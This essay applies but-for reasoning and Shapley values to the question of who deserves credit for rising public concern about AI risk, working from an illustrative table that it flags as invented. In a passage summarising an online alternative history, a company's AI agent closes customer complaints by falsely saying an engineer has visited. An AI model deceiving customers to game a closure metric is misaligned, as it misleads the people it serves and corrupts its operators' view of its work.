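Suppose Open Philanthropy would not have funded AI safety without *Superintelligence*, and certain research would not have happened without the money. Bostrom and the funder could then each truthfully say that none of that research would have happened without them, so but-for contributions don't have to add up to the actual total.

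A simple example has three sources. Writers (W) supply the argument, funders (F) pay people to develop and repeat it, and technology (T) makes it believable. The table gives the rise in awareness that each combination would produce.

| Sources present | Rise in awareness, in points |
|---|---|
| W only | 2 |
| F only | 0 |
| T only | 12 |
| W and F | 5 |
| W and T | 20 |
| F and T | 13 |
| W, F and T | 27 |

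The total of 27 points matches the rise in the Observatory's figure since December 2022, but the other six values are invented.

Without the writers the rise would have been 13 points, so their but-for contribution is 27 − 13 = 14. The funders' is 27 − 20 = 7 and the technology's is 27 − 5 = 22. These add up to 43, which is 16 more than the actual rise of 27. The sum is too large because some points appear only when both the writers' argument and the technology are present. Removing either one removes those points, so the sum counts them twice.

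When sources can replace one another, the sum of their but-for contributions is too small. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a but-for contribution of zero. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

### Averaging over every order

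In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit for a joint result. His method adds the sources one at a time and gives each the points it adds to the total. A source's Shapley value is the average of those points over all possible orders, of which there are six for three sources.

| Order of arrival | Writers add | Funders add | Technology adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, F, T | 2 | 3 | 22 |
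| W, T, F | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| F, W, T | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| F, T, W | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| T, W, F | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| T, F, W | 14 | 1 | 12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.5 | 3 | 16.5 |

Each row adds up to 27, so the averages do too. The writers came first. Using only the historical order would give them 2 points and the technology 22, because the argument had little effect until the technology made it believable. Averaging across the orders keeps the last source to arrive from getting all the credit for an effect that also needed the earlier ones.

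Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the general formula:

φᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)].

Here φᵢ is the share of source i, n is the number of sources, and v(S) is the rise that a combination S would produce. The sum covers every combination that includes i, and s is the number of sources in it. For the writers, this comes to

(2/6 × 2) + (1/6 × 5) + (1/6 × 8) + (2/6 × 14) = 7.5.

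No other rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable sources get equal shares, a source that never adds anything gets nothing, and a source's shares in two separate results add up to its share in the combined result.

The shares are only as accurate as the values of v. Suppose that after ChatGPT the writers would have found a large audience even without funders, so that writers and technology together would have produced 26 points instead of 20. The funders' share then falls from 3 points to 1, the writers' rises to 8.5 and the technology's to 17.5. In this example, changing any one of the six invented values by six points moves one share by two points and the other two by one point each. With all six kinds of source that people usually name, v would need values for 63 combinations, and we have observed only one of them.

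### Should donors use Shapley values?

Effective altruists usually judge a donation by its but-for effect. The philosopher William MacAskill defends this view in a passage from *Doing Good Better* that *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes. He argues that it matters whether good is done, not who does it, so people should compare the result of their actions with what would have happened anyway.

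Sempere thinks that judging donations by their but-for contributions can lead donors to a worse result. In one of his examples, two donors have $1,000 each. A shared project needs both donations and produces 15 units of good. Each donor could instead fund a separate project that produces 10. If both support the shared project, each has a but-for contribution of 15, so neither wants to switch to a separate project. But the two separate projects would have produced 20 units in total. Donors who used Shapley values would choose the separate projects, since each would get credit for 7.5 units from the shared project and 10 from a separate one.

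Critics reply that this advice fails once one donor has paid and can't get the money back. The other donor's $1,000 will then produce 15 units in the shared project and only 10 elsewhere, so leaving because the Shapley share of 7.5 is less than 10 would lose 5 units. Defenders answer that a correct calculation treats the first gift as fixed. That solves the problem, but it leaves only one decision, so the Shapley value equals the but-for contribution.

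A donor deciding what to fund in 2027 is in much the same position, because all past spending is fixed. Suppose donors had spent $300 million to earn their 3 points in the invented example, an average of $100 million a point. The next $100 million might add nothing if it paid people journalists already call, or several points if it reached an audience that had never heard the argument. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the Shapley value as an evaluation of a player's prospects before a game, and Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) have since defined a version for explaining why an event occurred. Neither version measures what more money would do now.

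Shapley values can also give credit to someone who did nothing. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on malaria nets. Otherwise, a government agency with no other use for its money would have spent $500,000 on them. The agency's but-for contribution is zero, but its Shapley value is $250,000, which leaves the charity with $750,000. Sempere regards the reduction as a penalty for displacing the agency's money. Dividing credit this way may be sensible for rewarding donors, but it's an odd explanation of where the nets came from, since the charity paid for all of them.

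How much credit a dominant funder deserves also depends on whether others could have replaced it. Sempere modelled a foundation that can pay for 250 of 500 possible projects, alongside ten smaller foundations that can pay for 20 each. If the projects' value declines gradually from the best to the worst, the large foundation gets about 8% of the credit, since the others could have paid for many of the best ones. If it is the only funder and can afford 450 projects, it gets 50%. Coefficient gives most of the money for AI safety, so its share depends heavily on whether smaller donors would have funded the same work.

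The result also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. In the awareness example, an analyst could count the writers as one group or as two people without changing any fact about what happened.

| How the writers count | Writers' total | Funders | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one group | 7.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
| As two people, both indispensable | 9.5 | 2.25 | 15.25 |
| As two people, either of whom would have been enough | 5.5 | 3.75 | 17.75 |

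Sempere found a similar effect in an example about vaccination in India, where a charity's reminders bring more people to government clinics. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 when it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Someone could therefore make donors look unimportant by dividing the other contributors into many necessary parts. The only protection is to choose the list of contributors before calculating, and to show the results for other reasonable lists.

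### Would someone else have made the argument?

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that most scientific discoveries would have happened without the people who made them. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are paying attention to the problem. His evidence included a list of about 150 independent discoveries and inventions that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922. He added that people had been rediscovering this idea for centuries. But according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he also thought individuals mattered, because a genius does the work of many lesser scientists and so speeds up progress.

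A list of coincidences doesn't show how common they are. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested Merton's idea on 12,564 influential papers that had largely replaced an earlier work in later citations, treating papers that replaced the same work as multiple discoveries. A few works were replaced by far more papers than Merton's mathematical model predicts, but the study still concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable, and that funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen. The evidence doesn't establish inevitability, because two papers can replace the same work without making the same discovery, and a database of published papers can't include discoveries that nobody made.

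Other studies suggest that, for most ideas, nobody else would soon publish the same thing. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* estimates that a scientist has a 2–3% chance of being beaten to a typical result. If that is the chance each year that someone else publishes an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. More people work on ideas that look important, so the yearly chance for those ideas may be higher. If it is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12%. Ideas are most easily lost when their importance becomes clear only later, because few people are looking for them. AI risk in 2000 fits that description fairly well.

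Wiener, Good, Fredkin and Posner all saw the danger, apparently without help from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. If they were also independent of one another, then four people saw it in the 45 years from 1960 to 2004, which suggests about a 9% chance each year that someone new would. But none of the four founded a lasting institute to work on it, so the chance that someone else would have founded one, as Yudkowsky did in 2000, may have been much lower.

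Such a chance can be turned into years brought forward. Suppose someone else would have founded a similar institute with probability p each year, and by 2023 at the latest, because ChatGPT had made the subject hard to ignore. The expected delay is

(1 − (1 − p)²³) / p.

If p is 10%, the delay is about 9 years, and if p is 2.5%, it is about 18. These numbers are rough, partly because p would have risen as AI improved. They also measure the delay in founding an institute, not the delay in public concern. Awareness was still only 7% in December 2022, so an institute founded in 2009 would have had 13 years to prepare before people began to listen. But it would have been too late to influence the founding of DeepMind in the same way, and it might have been too small to influence that of OpenAI.

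Groups that had little contact with each other offer a better test. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation, and New Things Under the Sun describes cases where one side lacked the other's discoveries for decades. Historians could check whether any AI researchers who had little contact with English-language forums worked out the argument before translations of Bostrom reached them.

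### Histories that did not happen

One alternative history, posted online, describes in detail a world without the early warnings. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton and Russell never worry, and nobody takes general AI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Language models still arrive, but later, as a dull cloud service that nobody considers intelligent. In 2025 a telecoms company's AI agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. Companies respond to such failures with better monitoring, and nobody calls for a pause. Development then catches up quickly, and by 2028 safety seems urgent, but it is probably too late.

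The story responds to people who blame Yudkowsky for speeding up AI and assume that without him, AI progress would have been slower and the world safer. The story's author says it isn't evidence.

One reader disagreed, and guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, the world of 2025 would look much like ours. AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind, and people would pay less attention to the danger. Philosophy courses already covered thinking machines, films showed robot takeovers, and Kurzweil was publishing forecasts. The author replied that technology doesn't develop on a fixed schedule, citing solar power, which people neglected for a couple of decades.

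The story can't be used to measure Yudkowsky's contribution because it also removes worries he may not have caused. Hinton said that progress in AI changed his mind, and Russell credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960. Without Yudkowsky, both men would therefore probably still have worried, even if Hinton did so later. If the story removes their worries too, we can't tell how much of the drop in concern is due to Yudkowsky's absence.

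Long stories are also less likely to be true than they seem. If a history has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Vivid details such as the telecoms company make a story more convincing, even though they lower its probability. A more useful history would follow several branches and give each a rough probability.

Evidence can support some of the steps in imagining a history without DeepMind and OpenAI. For example, a Google team outside DeepMind introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. That is a good reason to include language models in the imagined history. There is less reason to include the decision to make them very large, since OpenAI did much of the early work on that.

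A counterfactual that changes one meeting would be easier to check than one that changes thirty years. Suppose DeepMind's founders had never met Peter Thiel in 2010. A historian could find out which other investors they had approached, how those investors replied and how long the founders could have worked without pay. If another investor would have put in the same amount six months later, the meeting brought DeepMind forward by about six months. If everyone else had refused, DeepMind might never have started. Old emails could later disprove either conclusion.

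### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Some critics think the early warnings helped create the technology that later alarmed people. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people who feared superintelligence convinced entrepreneurs that it was achievable and enormously powerful, and that some of those entrepreneurs then set out to build it.

Landau-Taylor points to the links between Yudkowsky's circle and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and also to funding and recruitment. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. From 2015, AI companies recruited at effective altruism conferences. Salon (2024) makes a similar point about Jaan Tallinn, who fears that a race to build general AI could cause human extinction but invested early in DeepMind.

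Landau-Taylor says he foresaw this in 2013, when he asked two leaders of Yudkowsky's movement, including the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire people to build AI faster. By his account, both agreed that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would be larger. He published this recollection twelve years later, when he knew how things had turned out, so notes or emails from 2013 would be better evidence.

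The links show that people worried about AI helped start AI companies, but not that AI arrived sooner as a result. Thiel's and Tallinn's money sped up DeepMind only to the extent that other investors would have invested later or less. Altman's tweet crediting Yudkowsky doesn't settle this. The Indian news outlet DT Next reports that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and Alton's *The end is nigh* also credits him with a role in the introduction, but neither gives evidence about who else might have invested.

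The invented example assumed that the technology would have arrived at the same time without the writers. If the warnings sped up AI, the technology would have arrived later without them. Suppose this delay would have made its effect by summer 2026 six points smaller. Technology alone would then have produced 6 points instead of 12, and technology with funders 7 instead of 13. The writers' but-for contribution would rise from 14 to 20 points, and their Shapley value from 7.5 to 10.5. The technology's Shapley value would fall from 16.5 to 13.5, and the funders' would stay at 3.

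If awareness depended only on how advanced AI was, an eight-month delay in AI progress would have left awareness at 24% in summer 2026 instead of 34%. The reader of the alternative history guessed a range of delays that includes eight months.

The same reasoning applies to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If OpenAI owed its existence partly to people who feared AI, those people were a partial cause of the attack and of the alarm that followed. The early writers may thus have caused some of today's concern by speeding up the technology they feared. But without OpenAI, another company might have run similar tests with similar results.
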